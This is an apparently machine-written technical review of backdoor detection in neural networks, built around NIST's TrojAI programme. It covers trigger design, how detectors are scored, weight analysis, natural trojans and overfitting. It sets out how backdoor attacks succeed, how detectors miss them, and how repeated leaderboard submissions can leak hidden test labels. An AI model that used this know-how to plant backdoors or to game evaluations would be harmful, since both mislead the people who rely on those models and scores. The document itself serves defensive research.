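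Whether TrojAI's spectral-conditional triggers activate the backdoor depends on their colour. For example, a polygon might activate it only if the polygon is red. A reconstruction with the right outline but the wrong colour would then fail, even though it looks almost correct.

### Shape and texture

There is much less evidence on shape. Abad and colleagues used only square patches and list shape among the factors they did not study. TrojAI's polygons varied in their number of sides, but other properties varied too. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* changed a trigger's shape or pixel values after training and found that attack success depended on how closely the new version matched the original. This shows that a model can be sensitive to changes in a shape it has learned, but not that some shapes are easier to learn than others.

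Some newer work has examined texture. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* used a fine checkerboard as well as a plain black square to test whether its defence depended on the patch's appearance. TrojAI's test team added texture to the polygons in its object-detection rounds, expecting this to make them harder to reconstruct. In the February 2023 round, the best team's detectors were insensitive to texture, colour and number of sides. One weaker team's results varied with the number of sides and with grey polygons. Detectors from another team, SRI International, were if anything more stable when the polygons had texture. These findings all come from comparing models after the fact, so they can't settle whether texture helps an attacker.

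### Transparency

A trigger's transparency is one minus its mask value in the stamping formula. *TrojanZoo* varied transparency from 0 (solid) upwards, keeping the trigger at 3 by 3 pixels and the loss of clean accuracy below 3%, and found that transparency mattered more than size. The success of most attacks dropped sharply above a transparency of 0.6, where the trigger contributes less than 40% of each pixel's value.

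The simplest poisoning attack, with the patch from *BadNets*, succeeded 72% of the time on CIFAR-10 at a transparency of 0.8. A solid trigger of the same size succeeded 94.5% of the time in a separate *TrojanZoo* experiment. On the ten ImageNet classes, a 7-by-7 trigger at 0.8 transparency succeeded only 11% of the time, which is about chance, although the smaller solid trigger had reached 90%. An attack that optimises the trigger and the model together still reached 97%. A faint trigger therefore hinders an attacker who can only add images to the training set much more than one who controls the training.

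Fading a trigger hides it from people who look at the images, but not necessarily from someone inspecting the model. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks left in the images, in the model's internal representation of the images, and in its parameters. Patches and blended triggers made fairly small changes to the images but left large traces in the internal representation and the parameters. No family of attacks left small traces in all three. Tajalli and colleagues warn against treating any of these measurements as a general score for how well hidden a backdoor is, because a failed attack can also leave few traces.

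### Triggers that cover the whole image

Some triggers have no location. WaNet bends the whole image slightly, and SSBA adds a faint pattern that it computes separately for each image. When Abad and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training images, the best attack success rate was 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet, compared with 99% for a patch. When they poisoned 0.5%, the rate was at most 50% for SSBA and 12% for WaNet. They doubted that such attacks were practical for someone who can alter only a few images.

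The 2026 results are much better for WaNet. Tajalli and colleagues report 95% success on CIFAR-10 with 2% of the images poisoned, and 88% on TinyImageNet with 0.3%. The 2023 figures therefore apply more to WaNet under transfer learning than to WaNet in general. Unlike patches, though, WaNet could noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on clean images. That accuracy fell from 73% to 67% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, and from 88% to 79% in one setting on Imagenette, a small selection from ImageNet. With patches, it stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's on all four of the study's data sets.

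TrojAI's whole-image triggers are colour filters, which the test team called "Instagram triggers". One of them gives the picture a sepia tone. An inversion method that looks for a compact patch may find nothing unusual in such a model, or it may find some other weakness and report that. (A saliency map has a similar difficulty, because there is no region for it to single out.)

Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their most successful CIFAR-10 attacks, one setting for each combination of attack and network:

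| Trigger | Networks flagged as backdoored, out of four | Target label |
|---|---:|---|
| Green patch in the middle | 3 | Correct for two, wrong for one |
| WaNet | 2 | Not identified correctly |
| SSBA | 3 | More than one label named |

Neural Cleanse often flagged models with whole-image triggers as backdoored but failed to identify the target label. This is only a rough indication because so few models were tested. The comparison also included no clean models, so some of the flags may have had nothing to do with the trigger.

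### Why some backdoors should be easier to detect

Reese and colleagues include a theoretical account from a team at Indiana University Bloomington. It treats the model's normal task and the task that the backdoor adds as probability distributions over inputs and outputs. The further apart the two distributions are, the easier the backdoor should be to detect.

The distance grows with the trigger's tolerance, because more inputs activate the backdoor if slightly altered versions of the trigger also work. It also grows with how unusual the trigger makes an input. For example, a photograph with a neon triangle on it is much less likely to appear in ordinary data than the same photograph without one. Side effects, where the backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one on inputs without the trigger, increase the distance too. Finally, the distance depends on how far the outputs shift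 when the backdoor is active.

The account suggests why conditions on location and colour could make a trigger harder to find, since they reduce the range of inputs that activate it. It also implies a dilemma for the attacker, because a rare trigger won't go off by accident but puts the backdoor task at a greater distance from the normal task. The team derived upper and lower limits on this distance under idealised assumptions. The distance measures how different the two tasks are, but a particular detector may be unable to exploit that difference. Neural Cleanse, for instance, won't benefit from a conspicuous filter if it is searching for a patch.

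### What predicted the detectors' mistakes in TrojAI

TrojAI's test team studied the detectors' errors using its records of how it had made each model. For each detector that performed well enough, the team fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that predicts from a model's record whether the detector judged it correctly. It then used SHAP, the attribution method from the malware work, to estimate how much each entry in the record contributed to the prediction. The team analysed two image-classification rounds this way, and their results differ.

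| | February 2021 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | 14 detectors, 288 models | 96 detectors, 216 models |
| Accuracy of the model | Less accurate models were harder to judge | More accurate models were harder to judge |
| Number of classes | The two teams' detectors disagreed | Fewer than 15 classes was harder (76% judged correctly, against 87%) |
| Number of triggers | A single trigger was harder for one team | No clear effect |
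| Fog and rain in the images | Less was harder, but the team had not controlled it | More was slightly harder |

Surprisingly, detectors in the September 2022 round did better on models with whole-image filter triggers than on models with polygons or filters confined to one area. On backdoored models without a filter trigger, their accuracy was more than 20% lower. Reese and colleagues suggest that changing the entire image may be a poor way to evade detection. This doesn't contradict the point about compact patches, because not every detector in the round searched for one. The entries from the International Computer Science Institute, for example, analysed the models' weights, where a filter may leave clear traces even if a patch search handles it poorly. The developers also had training models with filters to practise on, which a user with one suspicious model would not have.

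All of these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Reese and colleagues note that the settings of the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, of which the analysis covered fewer than 300. If models with few classes also happened to have smaller triggers, the analysis could attribute the effect of one to the other. Reese and colleagues trust the 2022 results more because that round was better balanced, but even those results probably have error margins that are too narrow. The analysis appears to count each detector's verdict as a separate observation, so an object-detection round with 144 models yields over 10,000 observations, many of which come from similar detectors judging the same model.

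Some of the written conclusions also conflict with the results behind them. For the August 2022 object-detection round, the report's text says that bigger triggers made detection easier, but in its figures 89% of verdicts were correct for triggers under 6% of the object's area and 78% for larger ones. For the February 2021 round, the detailed analysis says that detection became harder as the share of triggered training images rose, while the summary lists a low share among the difficulties. Neither round can support a claim about trigger size or the share of triggered images without an experiment that varies them on purpose. Across most rounds, including those with text, the choice of a well-known network design or data set usually mattered little, while training settings such as the number of passes through the data often mattered a lot.

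### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A backdoor may have low attack success if its trigger is too small, faint or rare in the training data. TrojAI's admission checks removed such models from the rounds, so a team from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested whether detectors could find the rejected models. It measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance.

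The first test used models that answer questions about a passage of text. The official round required a score of at least 0.75 on triggered inputs, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The team ran every detector that the programme's teams had submitted up to March 2024 and found a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05, so detection evidently didn't depend on the backdoor working almost every time.

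The results were much less consistent with large language models. Four detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official models, whose triggers all worked at least 95% of the time. Their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models are too few to tell how steep the decline is. The team also did not repeat the test on image classifiers, where the size, colour and transparency of a trigger would have been easiest to control.

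## Scoring detectors that judge a whole model

In most TrojAI rounds, a detector received one finished model at a time and returned the probability that the model had a backdoor. The scores depend on the quality of the detector, who could see the test models, and how NIST turned the probabilities into a grade.

### Hidden models and sealed detectors

NIST split each round's models into three sets. It published the training set with a label for every model, so that teams could build their detectors. It kept the test set on its own server and used it for the official scores. It also withheld a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set by submitting repeatedly. In the August 2020 image round, the same process generated the 144 test models and the 1,104 public ones, and NIST released the test models only after the round closed.

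Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and shared the file with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's system checked for new submissions about every ten minutes. It copied each one to a separate virtual machine with one graphics processor, disconnected the machine from the network and ran the detector on the test models. The scores then appeared on a public leaderboard. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours. A second server with a few public models let teams check whether their container ran.

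NIST did not give the test models to the teams. Reese and colleagues explain that a researcher who had the models could step in when the detector got stuck, or solve the hard cases by hand, and the score would no longer measure the detector alone. A team might also study how the models responded to inputs and learn things about the backdoors that an automated tool would have missed. The programme's goal was to develop tools that an organisation could run on a purchased model without an expert on hand.

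The procedure made debugging slow. Research code often fails when run unattended, and a team whose container crashed could wait through several ten-minute cycles before seeing the error message. Detectors also had to meet time limits. In the August 2022 object-detection round, they had ten minutes per model, while existing inversion tools such as Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours on average. The leaderboard therefore ranked only methods that were fast enough, and may have left out slower methods that were more accurate.

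Sealed containers are easy to reuse for a while. When the third round opened, Kulp-McDowall told participants that the server had already run the new test models through every container still in the shared folders. For official results, the programme later required containers that could retrain themselves on a new collection of models as well as judge a single one. But when the test team tried to run older detectors on the September 2022 models, the detectors couldn't load them because PyTorch, the software library both relied on, had changed.

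The public training sets shrank over time. The four image rounds of 2020 and early 2021 each had at least 1,000 training models. The September 2022 round had 288, the February 2023 object-detection round had 121, and a 2024 round on network traffic had only 48. In some cases teams got just one clean model and one backdoored model. With 1,000 labelled examples, a detector can learn patterns specific to how one test team builds its models, and a user with a suspicious download has no comparable set of examples. The programme's goal was detectors that work on many kinds of model and need only a little calibration for a new one. An AUC of 0.9 is therefore a better result in a late round than in an early one.

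### Two ways to grade a probability

At first the main score was cross-entropy, which charges a detector for the probability it gave to the wrong answer. If p is the predicted probability of a backdoor, and y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the cost for one model is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and the score is the average over all the models. Lower is better.

If the model is clean, an answer of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.9 gives 2.30 and 0.99 gives 4.61. An answer of exactly 1 gives an infinite loss. Being more confident in a correct answer reduces the loss by much less. Lowering an answer from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the loss by about 0.1 if the model is clean, but increases it by 2.3 if the model is backdoored.

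The pass mark for the first round was a loss of 0.3465, half the loss from always answering 0.5. A detector that always gave the true answer a probability of 0.71 would barely pass.

Cross-entropy is also sensitive to errors in the ground-truth labels. The first round's 100 test models included two of the clean models that NIST had mislabelled as backdoored. A detector that correctly gave each a 0.01 probability of being backdoored would have had a loss of 4.61 on each, which adds 0.09 to the average. That is more than a quarter of the highest average that would pass.

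ROC-AUC ignores the size of the probabilities and looks only at their order. To compute it, take every possible pair of one backdoored and one clean model and count the share of pairs in which the backdoored model has the higher probability (a tie counts as half). Here are two invented detectors and six models:

| Model | Truth | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Backdoored | 0.90 | 0.999 |
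| 2 | Backdoored | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| 3 | Clean | 0.60 | 0.990 |
| 4 | Backdoored | 0.40 | 0.010 |
| 5 | Clean | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 6 | Clean | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The three backdoored and three clean models make nine pairs. Both detectors rank the models identically, with only one pair, models 3 and 4, in the wrong order, so each has an AUC of 8/9, or 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, they also make the same two mistakes. But A has a cross-entropy of 0.41 and B has 1.54, which is much worse than the 0.69 for a program that outputs 0.5 for every model (and has an AUC of 0.5).

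In the August 2020 image round, a trigger-inversion detector from Indiana University Bloomington had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times what always answering 0.5 would give. A detector that gives only flat yes-or-no answers could produce this result. On a test set where half the models are backdoored, it would get an AUC of 0.71 by being right 71% of the time. For its cross-entropy to average 6.19, each error would have to score about 21, which means giving the correct answer a probability of less than one in a billion.

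Such a detector could improve its cross-entropy without getting any better at finding backdoors. If it answered 0.71 instead of "yes" and 0.29 instead of "no", its cross-entropy would fall from 6.19 to 0.60, though it would flag the same models. TrojAI's teams soon learned to clip their probabilities in this way, and Reese and colleagues say they spent significant time on calibration, which means adjusting the probabilities to match how often the detector is right. Over the next two image rounds, Indiana's cross-entropy improved to 1.54 and then 1.35, which would have looked like steady progress on its own, but its AUC fell to 0.65 and then 0.61. The rounds were different, so these scores aren't strictly comparable.

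The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure for this reason, although in another passage Reese and colleagues describe the change as a move to using both ROC-AUC and cross-entropy. Cross-entropy still has some merit. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) calls it the strictly more difficult of the two measures, and somebody with a single suspicious model needs a well-calibrated probability, because a ranking is no help with only one model.

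The leaderboard also showed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. A wrong answer given with certainty receives a penalty of 1 and an answer of 0.5 receives 0.25, so a single bad answer has a limited effect on the average. The score rewards calibration without infinite penalties, but the programme gave it little weight.

### What AUC hides

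To use a detector, a user has to choose a cut-off score above which to reject a model. AUC averages over all cut-offs, including many that nobody would choose. It also doesn't depend on how common backdoors are. About half of TrojAI's models had a backdoor, but the share among models that people download is unknown and presumably far lower.

A detector's AUC does not depend on how common backdoors are, but the share of its alarms that are correct does. For example, a detector might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones at some cut-off. On a test set of 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 90% of its alarms would be correct. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the same detector run on 10,000 models would catch 9 of the 10 backdoored models and flag 999 of the 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its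 alarms would be correct. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be about 100 false alarms alongside the 9 correct ones.

Two detectors with the same AUC can raise very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose one detector scores 80% of the backdoored models above every clean model but can't distinguish the other 20% from clean ones. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A second detector scores 80% of the clean models below every backdoored one but can't distinguish the other 20% from backdoored ones, so its AUC is also 0.9. In the collection of 10,000, the first can catch 8 of the 10 backdoored models with no false alarms. To catch 8, the second has to flag 16% of the clean models, or about 1,600.

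A better measure for this purpose is the share of backdoored models that a detector catches at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate. TrojAI's test sets were too small to measure this reliably. The August 2020 test set had about 72 clean models, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 1.4%. Even a detector with no false alarms on 72 clean models could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. Measuring a rate of one in 1,000 would take several thousand clean models, and the test team needed 5 to 10 hours on a fast graphics processor to train even one of the simpler models.

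### Results in the image rounds

NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists the holdout scores of five submissions that had met the pass mark on the test set. Three met it again. The best, from the team IceTorch, had an AUC of 0.97 and a cross-entropy of 0.22, plus or minus about 0.10. The other two had cross-entropies of 0.40 and 0.41 with wider error margins, so they may have failed by chance.

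Reese and colleagues give a longer list for trigger inversion. The image rows are below, with AUC before the slash and cross-entropy after it.

| Round | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University Bloomington |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
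| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 / 0.17 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 / 0.28 | – | – |

Reese and colleagues listed only the 17 of 24 detection rounds in which they considered trigger inversion's performance acceptable, so averaging the table would overstate how well trigger inversion works in general. The list also omits IceTorch's 0.97, so its results aren't necessarily the best of each round. A dash in the table means only that the list has no entry.

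Purdue's detectors kept an AUC between 0.90 and 0.92 while the rounds went from single polygons to colour filters, adversarially trained models and models with several triggers, which suggests the team adapted to the changes. Smaller differences in AUC mean little, because a score of 0.90 on 72 backdoored and 72 clean models has an error margin of about 0.05 either way by a standard formula. Purdue's lead over SRI in August 2020 could therefore be luck.

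NIST warns on *Results*, the page that explains the leaderboard, that the scores apply only to the set of models in a round and do not indicate a detector's general quality. Results from the later rounds support this warning.

### Weight analysis compared with trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's rounds, especially once the models grew larger. In one image round, however, a very simple weight analysis method did considerably better.

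*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tests whether a linear classifier can separate clean from backdoored models using their weights as features. The method subtracts a reference model's weights from each model's weights, rescales the differences and flattens them into one vector. It keeps the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the two groups in the training set, then the 1,000 individual weights within those blocks that separate them best. Logistic regression on these 1,000 features gives the probability that a model is backdoored.

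The International Computer Science Institute used summary statistics of each layer instead of the raw weights. The table compares both approaches with the best listed result for trigger inversion, again giving AUC first and cross-entropy second.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Linear classifier on weights | Classifier on weight statistics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 / 0.17 | 0.96 / 0.26 | – |
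| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 / 0.48 | 0.99 / 0.10 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 1.14 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| LavaWorld agents, July 2023 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 1.00 / 0.08 | 0.99 / 0.09 |
| Randomized LavaWorld agents, August 2023 | 1.00 / 0.06 | 0.89 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.23 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 / 0.65 | – | 0.72 / 0.97 |

The entries for LavaWorld under trigger inversion need a caveat because SRI's published method for these agents does not explicitly invert a trigger, according to Reese and colleagues. The method measures how strongly each part of the agent's observation affects its choices and passes the results to a trained classifier.

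The linear classifier was nearly perfect in September 2022 but no better than guessing in February 2023. It learns to recognize backdoors from labelled examples, so it needs enough of them, and they have to resemble the test models. Both rounds used three network designs, but the number of training models fell from 288 to 121, or about 40 per design. The February models had also been trained on several different data sets, so a difference in their weights might come from a backdoor or just from different training images. Trigger inversion depends less on similar examples, and Purdue's detector still reached 0.93.

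The August 2022 round, also on object detection, fits this explanation. It had 144 training models, only two network designs and a single data set. Reese and colleagues note that such uniformity favours classifiers trained on other models, and the linear classifier matched Purdue's AUC in that round. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* concentrated on rounds with at least 40 training models per design, so its results also come from conditions that suit the method.

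Models trained from scratch are harder to analyze by their weights, partly because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes. Neurons mostly stay in place when models are fine-tuned from the same public model, so the weight at a given position has the same role in each of them, which isn't true of models trained from different random seeds.

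One remedy is to sort the weights within each block by size, which removes the arbitrary order but also loses the information about position. Reese and colleagues tested this on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose models started from random weights. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers (a newer type of image network) that classify German traffic signs. On TrojAI's September 2022 models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers, which suggests that those models shared starting weights. Consistent with this, the developers describe the TrojAI models they used as typically fine-tuned from public ones, but that seems to conflict with the test team's statement that it trained image classifiers from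 scratch whenever it could.

The sorted version of weight analysis can work with few training examples. On 400 small networks that classify pictures of clothing, it had an AUC above 0.95 after training on only 20 models. Its AUC reached up to 0.99 when the test models had a different trigger from the training models, a checkerboard in one case and a watermark in the other. But these networks had only three to five layers, and backdoors tend to be easier to detect in small networks.

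The International Computer Science Institute found that its detector became less accurate as the models got larger, with the data set and the type of trigger held fixed. A plausible reason is that a backdoor in a large network can consist of many tiny changes, while one in a small network requires a few big changes. A large network on an easy task has even more spare capacity for hiding a backdoor. The institute urges caution about this result because larger models also yield more statistics as inputs to the classifier, which then needs more training examples. The network designs also differed.

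The choice of features can matter more than any of this. SRI ran its own weight analysis on the September 2022 models, using histograms of the weights and of their eigenvalues (numbers that summarise the structure of a weight matrix). This analysis got an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.99 for the linear classifier. SRI suspects that the histograms were too coarse and that the analysis should not have ignored the order of the network's layers. A low score for one weight-analysis detector is therefore weak evidence that the weights contain no trace of the backdoor.

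Weight analysis is usually much faster than trigger inversion, because once somebody has built the classifier, checking a new model takes little computation, whereas trigger inversion starts a new search every time. The institute's detector took about ten minutes for all the models in a round on PDF malware, but 34 hours for the February 2023 object detectors, because it computed eigenvalues for many weight matrices. Weight analysis doesn't reveal the trigger, so the team from Perspecta and Indiana University Bloomington proposed using it to screen a large collection, then using trigger inversion to check the models it flags. This would also help with the false alarms in the example of 10,000 models, provided the two methods don't make the same mistakes.

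### Toolkits that set attacks against defences

Many researchers instead test defences by planting backdoors with several attacks, applying several defences to each backdoored model, and recording the results in a grid. *TrojanZoo* does this, and *BackdoorBench* (2024) does it on a larger scale, with 12 attacks, 16 defences, 5 poisoning rates, 4 network designs and 4 data sets. *BackdoorBench* reports on 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations.

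Unlike TrojAI's leaderboard, a grid lets a researcher hold the network, the data and the poisoning rate fixed, change only the attack, and see which defence fails. TrojAI's models also covered fewer kinds of attack, since most of the image rounds used only polygons or filters. Reese and colleagues concede that many early rounds focused on simple attacks.

The scores in such a grid usually measure repair. Many defences try to remove the backdoor or stop it from forming, and the researcher records the attack success rate and clean accuracy that remain afterwards. A defence can do well on both without ever judging whether the model had a backdoor. When TrojAI added rounds for repair in 2024, it combined the two rates into one score, called fidelity:

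fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair lowers ASR from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90%, fidelity is 0.90 × 0.947, or 0.85. A clean model has no attack to suppress, so the first factor is set to 1 and fidelity depends only on the loss of accuracy.

TrojAI included clean models in these rounds, so SRI could test how a simple repair, which deletes some of a network's weights, affected them too. After the repair, clean models classified only 51% of clean images correctly, compared with 71% for backdoored models. Repairing every downloaded model as a precaution would therefore do most of its damage to clean models.

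If every model in a grid has a backdoor, the results don't show this damage, and a detector can't raise a false alarm. *BackdoorBench* publishes its code, a leaderboard and a collection of models online, so others can easily repeat the experiments and add new attacks. However, developers can also adjust a defence on the same attacks used to grade it, which TrojAI's hidden test models were meant to prevent.

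## False alarms, overfitting and evasive backdoors

A high AUC shows that a detector separated the backdoored models in one collection from the clean ones. The detector may not perform as well on a user's own models. The clean ones may have weaknesses that the benchmark's clean models lacked, the backdoored ones may differ from those used to develop the detector, and an attacker may have studied the detector.

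### Why clean models raise alarms

Trigger inversion can return a small patch even when the model has no backdoor. If a road-sign classifier already confuses two similar signs, a slight alteration will change its prediction from one to the other, and the patch reflects this ordinary mistake. The search can also find adversarial examples, because it uses the same gradients that attackers use to find them.

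Natural trojans are even harder to distinguish from planted triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor vulnerability regardless of how it arose. The model must be accurate, one fixed way of altering inputs must make it assign the attacker's chosen label to most of them, and a person must still see the original class. By this definition, the researchers found 315 natural backdoors in 56 ordinary models from the Internet, with at least one in every model.

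One backdoor that nobody had planted was in a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the image, made the network assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues show beside it covers 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could flip the result for 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute such weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data.

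Existing scanners found at most 65 natural backdoors in the same models. Tao and colleagues found more partly because they searched more broadly. They modelled their search on 20 kinds of planted backdoor, including some that most scanners don't look for, whose pattern changes from image to image. Some of the natural backdoors they found work on only one class, such as one that makes a model classify cats as birds.

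### TrojAI's search for natural trojans

TrojAI's test team began with the detectors' mistakes. It took each team's best detector in a round and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. It called them candidates for a natural vulnerability, and counted them in the first twelve rounds:

| Type of model | Rounds | Clean test models | Candidates | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
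| Image classification and object detection | 6 | 590 | 35 | 6% |
| Text | 5 | 1,080 | 89 | 8% |
| PDF malware | 1 | 60 | 2 | 3% |

The share ranged from 1% to 14% in individual rounds. To see what the candidates had in common, the team compared their settings with those of 10,000 random groups of models. Candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training, even though the programme had used that training to make accidental weak spots less of a problem. In one text round, half the candidates used the same data set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 in the round.

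These patterns did not appear in every round. The team tested many settings, using a threshold that about one in twenty settings would pass by chance, and the February 2021 image round had only six candidates. More importantly, a candidate is just a clean model that many detectors got wrong, so it may have no trigger-like weakness.

The team therefore looked for weaknesses directly in the image classifiers from September 2022. It optimised patches to make each model consistently misclassify road signs. It tried three patch sizes, placed the patches on the sign or in the background, and repeated each attack five times. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, similar to the coverage of the real polygon triggers.

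Large patches worked well on both clean and backdoored models, since a large patch in the background can effectively become the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time only on backdoored models, and in many of those cases the attack had rediscovered the planted trigger. When the attack started from a class that a planted trigger affected, 73% of these successful patches led to the trigger's own target label. After the team excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, clean and backdoored models gave similar results, and no small patch on the sign exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

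The team also tried black patches, random noise and unfamiliar signs. These did worse than the optimised patches, so covering part of the picture doesn't by itself explain the results. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's scores.

That conclusion may not hold outside TrojAI. TrojAI's classifiers are accurate and adversarially trained, and they classify artificial scenes, so they probably have fewer exploitable weaknesses than a typical downloaded model, such as the ImageNet network that Tao and colleagues fooled with a tiny patch.

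Reese and colleagues also looked for misleading associations in training data. They give the example of a model that associates football pitches with schools, which would let someone disguise a military base by building a pitch there. The team trained a classifier on over a million satellite images, reached 67% accuracy, and compared its error rates by time of day, month, cloud cover and geographical zone. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed sharply from the rate at other times. But the team picked the largest difference among many possible time windows, which exaggerates the effect. They also did not test whether such weaknesses cause detectors to raise false alarms.

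There is no comparable count for large language models. Reese and colleagues have a chapter on natural trojans in these models, but their experiments use deliberately poisoned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 and measure how strongly the models' attention mechanism weights the trigger words. The text models in the table are smaller and do narrower tasks.

Two later studies did find false alarms with language models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it and checks for signs of a backdoor. The study found 2 false triggers in 1,185 iterations on clean models, both on Llama 3.2, where ordinary conversational drift looked like a backdoor. The rate per iteration is low, but one of the six models still had a false alarm. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a rule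 for detecting unusual weight changes flagged two tampered models and also a harmless fine-tuned one.

### Is a natural trojan a false alarm?

If a scanner reports the "tomatoes" weakness, a benchmark counts it as a false alarm because nobody planted it. This makes sense if the user wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, since a false alarm could lead them to accuse an innocent developer of sabotage. If nearly every ordinary model has a natural trojan, a scanner that flags all of them can't identify the suppliers who cheated. Its AUC would be 0.5 even if every weakness it reported were real.

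Tao and colleagues argue that natural and planted backdoors are equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either. They compare backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which programmers fix whether or not somebody introduced them on purpose. Retraining removed the weaknesses they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Reese and colleagues also see some value in such findings, since a few of the programme's methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

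Planted and natural triggers still differ for an attacker, who already knows a trigger they planted and can make it highly reliable, but has to find a natural one first. Tao and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model and a few sample inputs, which is realistic for a publicly downloadable model but less so for one that a company keeps private.

Both positions are reasonable, because where a weakness came from matters for judging the supplier's honesty, while how easily someone can exploit it matters for deciding whether the model is safe to use. TrojAI's labels record only the origin. A benchmark could score origin and exploitability separately if it also searched its clean models for weaknesses and recorded how often exploiting each one succeeded.

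### Detectors that learn the benchmark

A detector can overfit by memorising features of its training models that have nothing to do with backdoors. TrojAI's test team looked for this in the February 2021 image round by running submissions on the training, test and holdout models. Three early submissions from the team that included Purdue University did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and passed the round. SRI International's last submission showed the same trade-off. In both cases, a developer who looked only at training results would have picked the wrong version.

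Repeated submissions can also leak information about a hidden test set. Suppose a test set has 100 models and the leaderboard reports average cross-entropy. A team submits a program that gives a 0.9 probability of a backdoor for one model it can recognise, perhaps by an unusual number of classes, and 0.5 for all the others. Compared with answering 0.5 for every model, the score improves by 0.006 if that model has a backdoor and worsens by 0.016 if it is clean, so the team learns the label. At two submissions a day, it could learn all 100 labels in 50 days.

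Leakage can also happen without cheating. If a team tries 20 variants of a detector and keeps the one with the best test score, it partly selects for luck. If 20 detectors each had a true AUC of 0.90 and made independent errors on a test set of 72 backdoored and 72 clean models, the best of them would score about 0.95 on average. Variants of one detector make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller. A holdout set should reveal the inflated score, because the chosen variant is unlikely to be as lucky on new models.

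Reese and colleagues found that test scores for the February 2021 submissions they examined were not significantly better than holdout scores, though both were often worse than training scores. The detectors had overfitted to the public models but apparently not to the hidden ones.

Good holdout results show only that a detector works on other models from the same round, so the test team also ran detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 image rounds on each other's models. Purdue's August detectors had slight success on December's models and did poorly on February's. None of its December detectors did well on February's models. Its February detectors did well on August's models and reasonably on December's, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But the training models from those earlier rounds were already public, so this did not test the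 detectors on unfamiliar backdoors. SRI's February detectors did poorly on both earlier rounds.

### Sensitivity to a detector's own settings

Many detectors contain a classifier whose developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves. To see how much these choices matter, the test team took two of the best object-detection entries, one from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) and one from Purdue's team. It varied one setting at a time, retrained the detector for each of 128 values and ran it on 119 models. The counts of wrong verdicts give these averages:

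| Setting varied | ICSI: wrong out of 119 | Purdue: wrong out of 119 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of features considered | 24.5 | – |
| Learning rate | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| Number of decision trees | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Maximum depth of the trees | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Minimum examples needed to split a branch | 1.7 | – |
| Minimum examples at the end of a branch | 1.2 | – |
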